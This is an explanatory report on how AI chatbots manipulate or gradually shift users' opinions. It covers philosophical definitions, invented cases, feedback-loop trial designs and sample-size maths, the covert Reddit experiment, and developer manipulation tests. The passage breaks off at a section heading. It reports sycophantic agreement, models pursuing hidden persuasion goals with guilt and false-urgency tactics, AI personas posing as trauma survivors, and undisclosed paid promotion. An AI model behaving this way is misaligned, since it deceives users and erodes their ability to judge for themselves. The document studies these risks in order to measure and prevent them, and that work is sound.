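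A more important difference is that one chatbot can talk privately with millions of people. A broadcaster's slant can also move millions, but rivals hear the same words and can object. A friend's slant may go unchallenged, but it affects only a few people, and other people's friends will often lean the other way. If a chatbot's slant moved each of a million users by 2 points in differently worded conversations, nobody would see anything unusual in their own chat. Someone would have to compare many people's conversations to find the slant.

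## When is AI influence on opinion acceptable?

No single test separates acceptable from unacceptable influence. Almost any test would forbid an assistant to secretly promote a product and allow a chatbot to argue openly against a conspiracy theory. But the tests conflict on influence that nobody intended, that people enjoy, or that builds up from harmless messages, and feedback loops often involve all three.

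The strength of an influence doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. A doctor who talks a patient into a necessary operation may have more influence than a salesman who adds an unwanted warranty to a bill. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), separates the question of which influence is manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. Someone could therefore agree that a chatbot manipulated a user and still think the manipulation was justified.

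### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The weaknesses can be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as anxiety or debt.

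In one example, a doctor's contact details appear in a banner on a health website. This is fine, because visitors are looking for that kind of help. It would be manipulative to show a psychiatrist's advert to people who seem to have depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst, even if the advert contained the same information as the banner.

The argument depends on the value of autonomy, the ability to decide for reasons that you recognise and accept as your own. Hidden influence undermines autonomy even when it helps the person influenced. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. They would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because they wouldn't know why they had changed. On this view, manipulation always does some harm, though a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh it.

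This definition has trouble with open manipulation. If a companion chatbot writes that it will be lonely when the user logs off, the user can see the message's purpose and may still stay out of guilt. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence, because people can take account of an influence they have noticed. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, isn't trying to hide anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, but one that misses guilt trips and similar tactics. People also can't always take account of an influence they know about, as the failed warnings about biased writing assistants showed.

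### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal adverts, if they worked, but almost nothing that people normally call manipulation. A liar, for example, needs the listener to reason from the lie. A looser version covers all influence that doesn't rely on facts and arguments, but this is far too broad because it includes graphic health warnings and dressing well for a job interview.

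On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or an excessive focus on a minor point. Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what is faulty. If it is the manipulator's own, someone who believes a conspiracy theory isn't manipulating anyone by spreading it. That standard is hard to apply to a chatbot because, as Jones and Bergen note, researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs.

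Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which work by pressure. They make refusing unpleasant but still leave the person a real choice. Noggle's recent account covers both kinds of manipulation by treating each as a way of causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement. It is less clear that everyone who gives in to pressure is making a mistake. A parent whose child keeps nagging for a phone, for example, might reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth buying one.

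*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the account helpful for deliberate uses of AI, such as fraud, but much less helpful for unintended manipulation, which might be the greater threat.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation requires less intent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. This description fits a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, because the training rewards replies that users like, whether or not they give good reasons. The account may be too broad, though. A film director can make an audience cry without caring whether it has a good reason to cry, and few people would object.

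### Applying these ideas to AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation using four features, none of which requires the system to have a mind.

| Feature | Meaning for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people improves its score in training | It may never learn to exploit the incentive, or may manipulate without one by copying human writing |
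| Intent | It behaves as if it had planned its effect on people | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how it is trying to change them | It is unclear how much they need to know |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise | People disagree about which changes are bad |

One way to look for intent is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users may be an example, because it changed tactics when they filtered its training data.

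Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation would make it too broad, because a system trying random actions during training might manipulate someone once by accident. Carroll and colleagues also argue that some intentional influence isn't manipulation. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it couldn't influence students, and students can agree to that influence.

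*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests also looking for intent outside the AI, in what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects someone could have foreseen. The last resembles negligence, where a person is at fault for ignoring a likely harm even if they didn't want it.

### Process and outcome

Influence can harm people through its results or through the way it works. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call these outcome harm and process harm. Fair persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, for example if an AI gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder. Manipulation does process harm even if the result is good, because it interferes with the person's ability to decide.

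El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories might help one user and endanger another who is underweight. But the process can also be hard to judge, since a fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and then shame a client about their body.

Process and outcome also don't reliably go together. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards.

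How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A developer therefore can't estimate harm to users just by counting tactics, and a chatbot that changes few minds isn't necessarily honest. The Google DeepMind researchers included changes that fair arguments may have caused. For ethical reasons, they also avoided exposing participants to serious harm, so the relationship could be different when people have more to lose.

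### Would the person endorse it?

These definitions are hard to apply to a particular conversation, so simpler tests are also useful. One test, which follows from the idea of autonomy, is whether the person would endorse the influence after a full explanation of its aim and methods. According to Jones and Bergen, someone persuaded by fair means understands why their belief changed and accepts the new one, while someone who was manipulated feels "played".

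The test becomes circular when the influence has changed the person applying it. In the earlier example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until an AI turns him into a believer. Afterwards he will probably approve of the AI's influence, because he thinks it showed him the truth. Asking him beforehand avoids this problem, but people can't know in advance which arguments will convince them. A student might reject views at 18 that she will hold for good reasons at 22.

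Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after the influence. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If they approve both times, the influence is probably acceptable. If they object beforehand but approve afterwards, it could be education or indoctrination. It may help to ask about the method separately from the conclusion, since Bob might be glad to know "the truth" but dislike learning that the AI's training rewarded it for his reactions.

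A full explanation also has to include what the AI left out. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about recent crashes. You might overestimate the risk because you didn't hear about the far larger number of flights that landed safely, and checking each statement wouldn't reveal the problem because they are all true.

True claims can also mislead people when there are too many to check. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were free to reject each of the AI's claims but didn't have time to check them all. El-Sayed and colleagues say that using technical language a listener can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Presenting arguments too fast to check could also be manipulation of this kind, at least if the person has to decide straight away.

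### Could the person have refused or left?

The exit test is most useful against pressure and less useful against hidden influence, because people are unlikely to leave a conversation over a motive they can't see. Refusing an AI's suggestions may not help either, since a biased writing assistant shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none.

Leaving can also be hard for someone who depends on a chatbot for companionship, and it achieves little if other companies' models have the same slant. On the other hand, the test would rule out some influence that most people accept, such as that of schools, which young children can't leave.

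### Is it better than the influence it replaces?

People who don't ask a chatbot often ask someone else or read something else, so it is reasonable to compare the chatbot with that alternative. Suppose unemployment is 5%, and a user would estimate it at 15% after watching a misleading video, 8% after talking to a chatbot, and 5% after reading official statistics. The user's estimate is much more accurate after the chatbot than after the video, but less accurate than after the statistics, and nobody can observe which of those two sources the user would have chosen without the chatbot.

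Judging a recommender system's influence also depends on what it is compared with. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's system or no platform at all. A company can make almost any product look good by choosing a bad enough alternative. People's opinions would also have changed without the AI, and whether those changes should count as normal is a political question.

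The fact that newspapers and friends are biased doesn't justify deliberately biasing a chatbot. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other doesn't entitle a job applicant to push a rival out of the door.

### Five cases

These cases are invented, and small changes to them could change the answers:

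- **Conspiracy theory:** A bot says it will argue against a user's conspiracy theory, then does so with accurate evidence.
- **Smoking:** A user asks for a companion that will help them stop smoking. It sends encouragement, health warnings and reminders about their children.
- **Quarrel:** A chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel with their partner, because its training rewarded agreement.
- **Product:** An assistant recommends a product because the manufacturer paid for this, but doesn't mention the payment.
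- **Politics:** An operator secretly instructs a chatbot to favour one party's policy, using only true facts.

| Test | Conspiracy theory | Smoking | Quarrel | Product | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | No | Not if intent is required | Yes | Yes, it exploits trust |
| Bypassing reason, trickery or pressure | No | Some pressure | Trickery, through false confidence | Trickery about the motive | Trickery about the motive and the evidence |
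| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Intent only | Intent only | Incentive, some covertness, possible harm | Intent, covertness, some harm | Intent, covertness, disputed harm |
| Process harm | Little | Little, unless it shames the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome harm | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, including to the partner | Usually small | Small per person, possibly large in total |
| User would endorse it | Probably, at least afterwards | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | May depend on their politics |
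| User could refuse or leave | Yes | Yes | Yes, but sees no reason to | Not knowingly | Not knowingly |
| Compared with an alternative | Better than a conspiracy forum | Probably better than no help | Worse than an honest friend | Worse than an independent review | Worse than a labelled party advert |

The conspiracy case is harder to judge if the bot hides its aim because the user would refuse an open argument. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. On that view, the bot should argue openly whenever doing so works about as well, and the experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing from evidence can work.

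A bot that argues people into a conspiracy theory could also be open about what it is doing and easy to leave. The objection would then have to be that its claims are false or its effects are harmful. Both objections depend on someone knowing which claims are true, so an AI company's promise of a fair process isn't enough.

The smoking companion is acceptable mainly because the user asked for it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly accept persuasion from coaches and weight-loss programmes. But on the third day the user may want a cigarette and try to switch the companion off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. Manipulating her into staying away could support her own decision, but it would still be better to find another way. One solution is to let users decide beforehand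 how hard the companion should push and how long it should wait before switching off. Their consent covers only persuasion about smoking, so it wouldn't justify using the same reminders to sell a subscription.

In the quarrel case, the main disagreement is over whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, the chatbot didn't manipulate the user, but on Klenk's account it did if it replied without regard to whether the user had good reasons. The user also contributed to the influence by telling one side of the story and perhaps hoping for agreement. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception" to such subtle, everyday influence, in which users are involved in their own deception.

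The user's approval is weak evidence here, because Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted the flattering replies. The endorsement and exit tests are also incomplete whenever influence on one person affects another, because nobody asks the other person, here the partner, who may have the most to lose. A chatbot can still be kind to an upset user by acknowledging that the quarrel was painful without deciding who was to blame.

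Nearly every test counts against the undisclosed promotion, although the user may be happy with the product. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. This makes the outcome less harmful, but the assistant still concealed why it recommended the product, and users might have trusted it less if they had known. Susser and colleagues make a similar criticism of adverts designed to look like ordinary posts.

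It is unclear whether a chatbot can be neutral about politics, because it has to put some arguments before others, just as a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. But that unavoidable choice is clearly different from an instruction to favour one side. Users may judge such an instruction by whether they like the party it favours, so a fairer test is whether they would accept the same instruction in favour of that party's opponents.

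Even publishing such an instruction may not be enough, because few readers of X's guideline on "mainstream narratives" could have guessed how it would slant Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. The company is less to blame if the slant was unintentional, but the effect on readers was the same.

### Can a loop be wrong if every message is acceptable?

In another invented example, a man is 30% sure that his neighbour is poisoning his plants. He mentions it to a chatbot every few days, and each reply makes him 2 percentage points more certain than the evidence justifies. A reviewer who allows errors of up to 3 points would approve every reply. If none of the effect fades, the man is 90% sure after 30 replies.

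The basic case for judging the trajectory, meaning how a person's views change over the whole series of messages, is that small effects can add up. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a person who stays on a platform instead of doing the laundry, which hardly matters once but could eventually add up to years of lost time.

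Some problems appear only across a series of messages. Suppose a chatbot mentions one true argument for a policy each week and never one against it. No single message is one-sided, because a message with one argument has to leave out the others. The slant is visible only when many messages are read together. A feedback loop can therefore be wrong even if every message in it passes a reasonable check, though a perfect reviewer who remembered all the earlier messages might object to the later ones.

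Friendships, education and religion also shape people gradually, usually without their agreement to each step. A student may finish an economics degree with very different politics and defend them using what she learned there. If gradual change were wrong in itself, hardly anyone's beliefs would be acceptable. The philosopher Sarah Buss, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that even manipulation is often harmless or valuable between people, for example in the early stages of a romance. Susser and colleagues accept that nobody becomes autonomous alone, because other people teach us how to make decisions and give us options to choose from.

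This is a good objection to judging a trajectory by how far someone has moved, but a weaker one to judging it by whether they can still correct their beliefs. A good teacher introduces students to opposing arguments and prepares them to manage without her. By contrast, the man with the dying plants would be in a bad position if he had stopped asking anyone but the chatbot, even if his suspicion turned out to be true.

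People already apply this standard to each other. They criticise a sect that slowly separates its members from their families, and they recognise that a relationship can become controlling through remarks that each seem trivial. The comparison with human relationships is therefore a reason to judge an AI's gradual influence by the same standard as a person's, not a reason to ignore it.

The drawback of judging how opinions change over time is that someone has to examine months of private conversations and decide which changes are bad. Susser and colleagues recommend collecting less data about people, since detailed profiles make manipulation easier. That is a reason to study volunteers and test chatbots before release instead of monitoring every user.

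A developer can be responsible for a pattern it should have foreseen in a chatbot's replies, even if each reply was acceptable on its own, the chatbot had no plan, and no employee read the conversation. This would have been harder to argue before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. A developer that now trains on users' approval without checking for sycophancy is ignoring a known risk.

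## How can influence be measured over months?

To find out whether a chatbot gradually changes people's opinions, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. This comparison may only measure persuasion, so to detect a feedback loop, they also have to stop the chatbot from adapting to some randomly chosen participants and see whether those participants' opinions change less. Kalla's eight-week experiment compared groups over time, but none of its groups was designed to isolate a feedback loop.

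### What each method can show

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides research on long-term chatbot use into three kinds. Controlled trials assign people to chatbots at random, so they can show what caused a change, but participants have to use the chatbot on the researchers' schedule. Field studies observe ordinary use but can't separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in a person's life. Simulations use language models in place of human users, which avoids putting people at risk but doesn't measure real people's opinions.

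The table divides these further and adds experiments inside ordinary use, which combine random assignment with natural behaviour.

| Method | What it shows best | Main weakness | What it can show about a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Immediate effect of one conversation | People have to pay attention | Size of the first shift |
| Longitudinal randomised trial | Effect of weeks of assigned use | Unnatural schedule, dropout | Whether effects build up, and why, if it breaks the loop for some people |
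| Field experiment in ordinary use | Effect at the exposure people choose | Small effects require huge groups | The same, in more realistic conditions |
| Conversation logs | Who wrote what, and when | No random comparison, and companies hold most logs | Whether each side's messages predict the other's |
| Natural experiment around a model release | Sudden changes across many users | A release changes many things at once | That the model affects users, but not that they had shaped it |
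| Simulated users | Possible mechanisms and dangerous cases | Simulated people may not behave like real ones | Whether a loop is possible |

Longitudinal trials can detect effects that a single session would miss. Gausen describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged people to treat it as a companion and how much contact they had with it. Over the month, participants sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to moderately companionable versions, so comparing only the least and most companionable versions would have missed the strongest effect.

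Whether researchers assign topics also affects what a trial can show. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received a set topic each day, while others could talk about anything. Setting topics guarantees exposure, but researchers can't see how often a subject would have come up naturally. Kalla's chatbot waited for its topic to come up, which is more realistic but makes a small effect harder to explain, because the arguments may have been either weak or rare. Researchers can tell which only if they count how many arguments each person received.

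Natural experiments are cheaper but harder to interpret. For example, the changes in WildChat conversations after updates to ChatGPT have several possible explanations besides lock-in. A company could avoid most of this uncertainty by giving an update to a random half of its users first and following both halves for months. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic update compared users in this way, but it measured whether they liked the model and came back rather than what they believed.

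Simulations are least reliable over long periods, because simulated users tend to behave less realistically as conversations continue. They can also mislead over short periods. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

### What separates a harmful trend from a harmful session?

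Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation, this might be curiosity about the subject, but spread over ten weekly conversations, it could be a sign of something more serious. A system that counts messages but ignores dates can't distinguish the two cases, because the amount of text is similar. Analyzing each conversation separately, as the search of 1.5 million Claude conversations did, can't distinguish them either.

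A worrying trend in someone's messages doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm. Someone may mention low mood every week because they are depressed and find the conversations helpful. To tell whether the chatbot caused harm, researchers need to know how the person was doing at the start and how similar people fared without it.

In an invented example, a woman talks with a chatbot for three months, and her confidence that her sister is cheating her rises from 30% to 35%, 41% and then 48%. If women in similar quarrels who don't use a chatbot go from 30% to 45%, the chatbot probably accounts for about 3 of the 18 points. The comparison could still mislead if more suspicious people are more likely to use a chatbot.

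Another clue to a feedback loop is whether change speeds up. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the point where this happens by treating a person's conversations as a series of measurements. The woman's confidence rose by 5, 6 and then 7 points, as it would in a growing loop, whereas rises of 5, 3 and 2 points would suggest that her opinion was settling. But her confidence could also have risen faster because the sister did something suspicious in the third month, so acceleration alone can't identify a loop.

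Researchers also have to decide how to measure a person's beliefs and moods. Questionnaires interrupt ordinary use, and software that infers them from messages can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that someone who never mentions a symptom may still have it, and that many scales reflect Western assumptions.

Long-term measurement doesn't replace checking individual conversations, because a single reply that encourages someone to stop taking essential medicine can cause serious harm before there is any trend to measure.

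### A trial that could detect a loop

Most persuasion experiments test only whether the chatbot affects the person. The following design also tests the return link, from the person's changed view to the chatbot, by breaking it for some participants:

1. Recruit people who already discuss a recurring subject with a chatbot, such as a conflict at work. Record their opinion and how certain they are.
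2. Randomly assign them to one of three versions. An adaptive version works normally, with memory. Another has its memory switched off, so every session starts afresh. A fixed-stance version remembers facts about the user, but software keeps its position on the subject where it was after the first session.
3. Every week, ask participants for their opinion again. Also put the same test questions to each person's chatbot, and have raters who don't know the group score how far its answers lean towards the user's side.
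4. Continue for at least 12 weeks, then question everyone again some months after they stop.

Switching off memory is simple but breaks the link only between sessions, because the model still adapts within each conversation. It also makes the chatbot less useful, so people may use it less. The fixed-stance version avoids both problems if the software works. Sending everyone the same prewritten replies would break the link more completely, but few people would spend 12 weeks talking to a chatbot that ignored what they wrote.

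If the chatbot only persuades, opinions should change by about the same amount in the adaptive and fixed-stance groups. If there is a feedback loop, the adaptive chatbot's answers should move with the user's opinion, and the gap between the groups should grow. In the invented example below, both chatbots push each person's opinion by 1 point a week, and 70% of any shift remains the next week. The adaptive chatbot also adds a push equal to 20% of the previous week's total shift.

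| Time | Shift with fixed stance | Shift with adaptive chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 2.5 points | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 8 weeks | 3.1 points | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 12 weeks | 3.3 points | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |

An experiment with one session would find no difference between these chatbots. In the long run, the shifts level off at 3.3 and 10 points, from which researchers could calculate the gain:

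gain = 1 − (fixed-stance shift / adaptive shift) = 1 − 3.3 / 10 = 0.67

This means each point of shift leads to another 0.67 points before it fades. A trial that stopped after 12 weeks would underestimate the gain, at 0.54, because opinions in the adaptive group would still be shifting.

Detecting the training loop takes a different experiment, which only a developer could run at full scale. The developer could give a random half of its users a model with a slight, harmless slant, such as a preference for short sentences, and then train two new models from the same starting point, one on each half's ratings. If the model trained on ratings from users of the slanted model preferred shorter sentences than the other, the slant would have passed into it through those ratings. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment several times, perhaps with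 small models.

To measure feedback loops that spread between people, researchers would have to randomise whole communities. Otherwise, participants with the adaptive chatbot could influence their friends in the comparison group, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

### How many people would a trial need?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, this requires:

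people per group = 15.7 / (effect in SD)²

If researchers measured the same opinion beforehand, they can multiply the number of people they need by (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. If the correlation is 0.8, the earlier answers account for 64% of the variation in the later ones, so researchers need only 36% as many people.

| Effect to detect | Correlation with prior measurement | People per group |
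|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, as in Kalla's single overt conversation | Not used | About 121 |
| 0.034 SD, as in Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion | Not used | About 13,600 |
| 0.034 SD | 0.8 | About 4,900 |

The covert effect is about a tenth the size of the overt one, so detecting it takes more than 100 times as many people. If people's opinions at the start and end of a study correlated at 0.94, as in the control group in *The AI's Poker Face*, 1,600 people per group would be enough. Opinions measured months apart will probably correlate less closely, which would mean more people are needed.

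A feedback loop's effect grows over time, so a longer trial may need fewer people. If opinions in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the gap between the adaptive and fixed-stance groups takes about 12,000 people per group after 4 weeks but about 650 after 12 weeks, even without using the prior measurement.

Ruling out a small effect is as hard as detecting it. Suppose a study has 1,050 people per group, roughly the size of Kalla's groups if they were equal, and a correlation of 0.8. Its margin of error would be about ±0.05 SD. An estimate of 0.034 SD would therefore be compatible with no effect or with an effect of about 0.085 SD, roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Such a study could show that covert persuasion is much weaker than an overt conversation, but it couldn't show that covert persuasion has no effect.

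If covert persuasion had no effect, a study would need about 4,900 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Ruling out an effect half that size would take about 19,600 per group. Studies this large are feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but very expensive for a university that has to pay its participants.

Showing that an effect grows is even harder with a small study. Teng and colleagues tested 53 people, using an index of how far their moral judgements moved in the intended direction. The difference between the persuasive and neutral chatbots rose from 0.107 immediately afterwards to 0.128 two weeks later, but people's scores also varied more by then.

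### What could make the results misleading?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before continuing the survey. This makes sense when comparing messages, but people at home can close the window. In a trial lasting months, researchers should keep every participant in their assigned group when analyzing the results, including people who stopped using the chatbot, so that the results reflect both how many people the influence reaches and how strong it is.

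Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think researchers want. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) notes that this is more likely if one group talks to a chatbot while the other only fills in a survey. The same paper cites evidence that telling participants a study's purpose barely changes its results, so the problem may be smaller than it seems. But asking about the same policy every week could also make people think harder about it or try to keep their answers consistent. Researchers could mix in unrelated questions and have some participants answer only at the beginning and end.

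**Dropout and inattention.** *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political arguments with an AI, discarded 27% of the complete first-session responses after quality checks. At that rate, a trial that needs 4,900 usable participants per group has to recruit about 6,700 per group.

Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between groups. Suppose half a group starts at 40 on a 100-point scale and half at 60. If the chatbot annoys a fifth of those at 40 so much that they quit, the average rises from 50 to 51.1 although nobody changed their mind. Comparing each remaining person with their own earlier answer avoids this error. It doesn't help if people quit because the chatbot made them more opposed to its position, since that change goes unrecorded.

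**Models can change during a study.** After the 2026 midterm elections, ChatGPT became more likely to name a candidate who matched the user's priorities, so a trial that spanned the election would have tested a chatbot whose behavior changed partway through. Researchers can use a frozen version of a model, but it may be out of date by the time they publish. If they don't use one, they should run all groups at the same time so that any update reaches every group at the same point in the study.

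People may change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that earlier research measured almost only attitudes. Its experiments also gave people the chance to sign petitions, and AI conversations had sizeable effects on political actions as well. A long trial could track what people do outside the study, though this would require more personal data.

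### Is it acceptable to experiment on people secretly?

Covert experiments avoid some of these problems because people behave naturally, but they also give people no chance to refuse. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes one such experiment, in which University of Zurich researchers used AI for months to post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another model inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts to personalise the replies.

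The forum's rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI-generated comments. An ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow all of the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't legally binding. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

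The researchers defended the experiment as low-risk and argued that malicious actors could already use the same methods to manipulate elections. That is a good reason to study covert persuasion, but it doesn't show that the study had to involve people who hadn't agreed to it. The moderators noted that OpenAI researchers had run experiments with data from the same forum without experimenting on non-consenting people. The false identities also made the results harder to interpret, because readers may have been swayed by their trust in a supposed survivor's experience rather than by the AI's argument.

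The best defence of covert research is that some questions are hard to answer otherwise, because people who know that a chatbot will argue for a particular tax may resist it or look for its arguments. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by getting consent in advance without naming the subjects. Participants agree to use a chatbot that may try to influence them, learn the subjects at the end, and can then withdraw their data. This is less natural than a secret experiment, but it wouldn't draw in other people, as posts on a public forum do.

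Participants also need an explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they could donate to non-profits and try food supplements that didn't exist. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they understood. Participants in a loop trial need further protection because, if the loop is real, some will finish with stronger beliefs than they would otherwise have had. Researchers could avoid subjects such as paranoia and illness, stop the trial for anyone whose opinions change too quickly, and check that the effect fades after they explain the study.

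### How do developers and institutes test for manipulation?

Gausen lists five approaches, from least to most demanding. Testers can check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone, run conversations with simulated users, ask experts to provoke bad behaviour, analyse logs from real use, or run randomised trials with people. Refusal tests and simulations are the most common because developers can repeat them often. They show how a model behaves, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

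*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often AI models attempt to persuade on clearly harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested did so in about a quarter of cases. Among models released in the following months, the paper found attempt rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini had become worse.

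Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts at manipulation and effects on participants. Participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards, then rated their beliefs again and decided whether to sign a petition, invest a bonus or take a similar step. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive.

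Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are correlations, so Gemini may have used fear and guilt more often with people who were already resisting. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. So a model that passes the test on one subject in one country could fail it on another subject or in another country.

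Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes this level as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Lower alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

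According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it did not reach the alert threshold. The report calls the manipulation level exploratory.

The quoted definition could include gradual influence, but it sets no period over which to measure change, and the published tests cover a single interaction. The threshold also concerns misuse, so it might never be reached by a chatbot that slowly reinforced its users' suspicions because of how it was trained. The April 2026 framework added lower "tracked" levels for less severe risks, but none for manipulation.

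A harmful update could also go without a full assessment. The framework requires a new assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs substantially better, and if those changes could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An update that only made a model more flattering, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, might not meet those conditions.

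The AI Security Institute's month-long trial comes closer to measuring gradual influence, because it varied both the model's behaviour and people's exposure. But it studied attachment to the AI rather than opinions about the world, and it didn't set a limit on how much change is acceptable.

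## Which safeguards can interrupt a harmful loop, and do they work?

Telling people what a chatbot is meant to persuade them of has the best evidence of any safeguard, and it roughly halved the chatbot's effect in a large experiment. But this only helps when there is an aim to disclose, and warnings seem to do little against a chatbot that simply agrees with its user. Changing the chatbot is more promising for that problem, though there is little evidence on how such changes affect people's beliefs over months.

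### Which link to cut

A safety valve is a safeguard that slows or interrupts a feedback loop once influence has begun to build. How much it helps depends on which link it weakens. In the invented trial from the previous section, a chatbot pushes someone's opinion by 1 point a week, 70% of any shift survives until the next week, and the chatbot adds an extra push equal to 20% of the shift so far. The total shift levels off at 10 points. If the extra push were 40%, it would exceed the 30% that fades each week, and the total would keep growing.

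| Safeguard | Long-run shift if the extra push is 20% | Long-run shift if the extra push is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | Keeps growing |
| Halve the steady push only | 5 points | Keeps growing |
| Talk every two weeks instead of every week | 3.2 points | 9.1 points |
| Stop the chatbot adapting to the person | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Halve both pushes | 2.5 points | 5 points |

The stronger loop grows because the chatbot responds to the person, so halving the steady push doesn't stop it. A safeguard that weakens this response can stop the growth, even if the safeguard is far from perfect.

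### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

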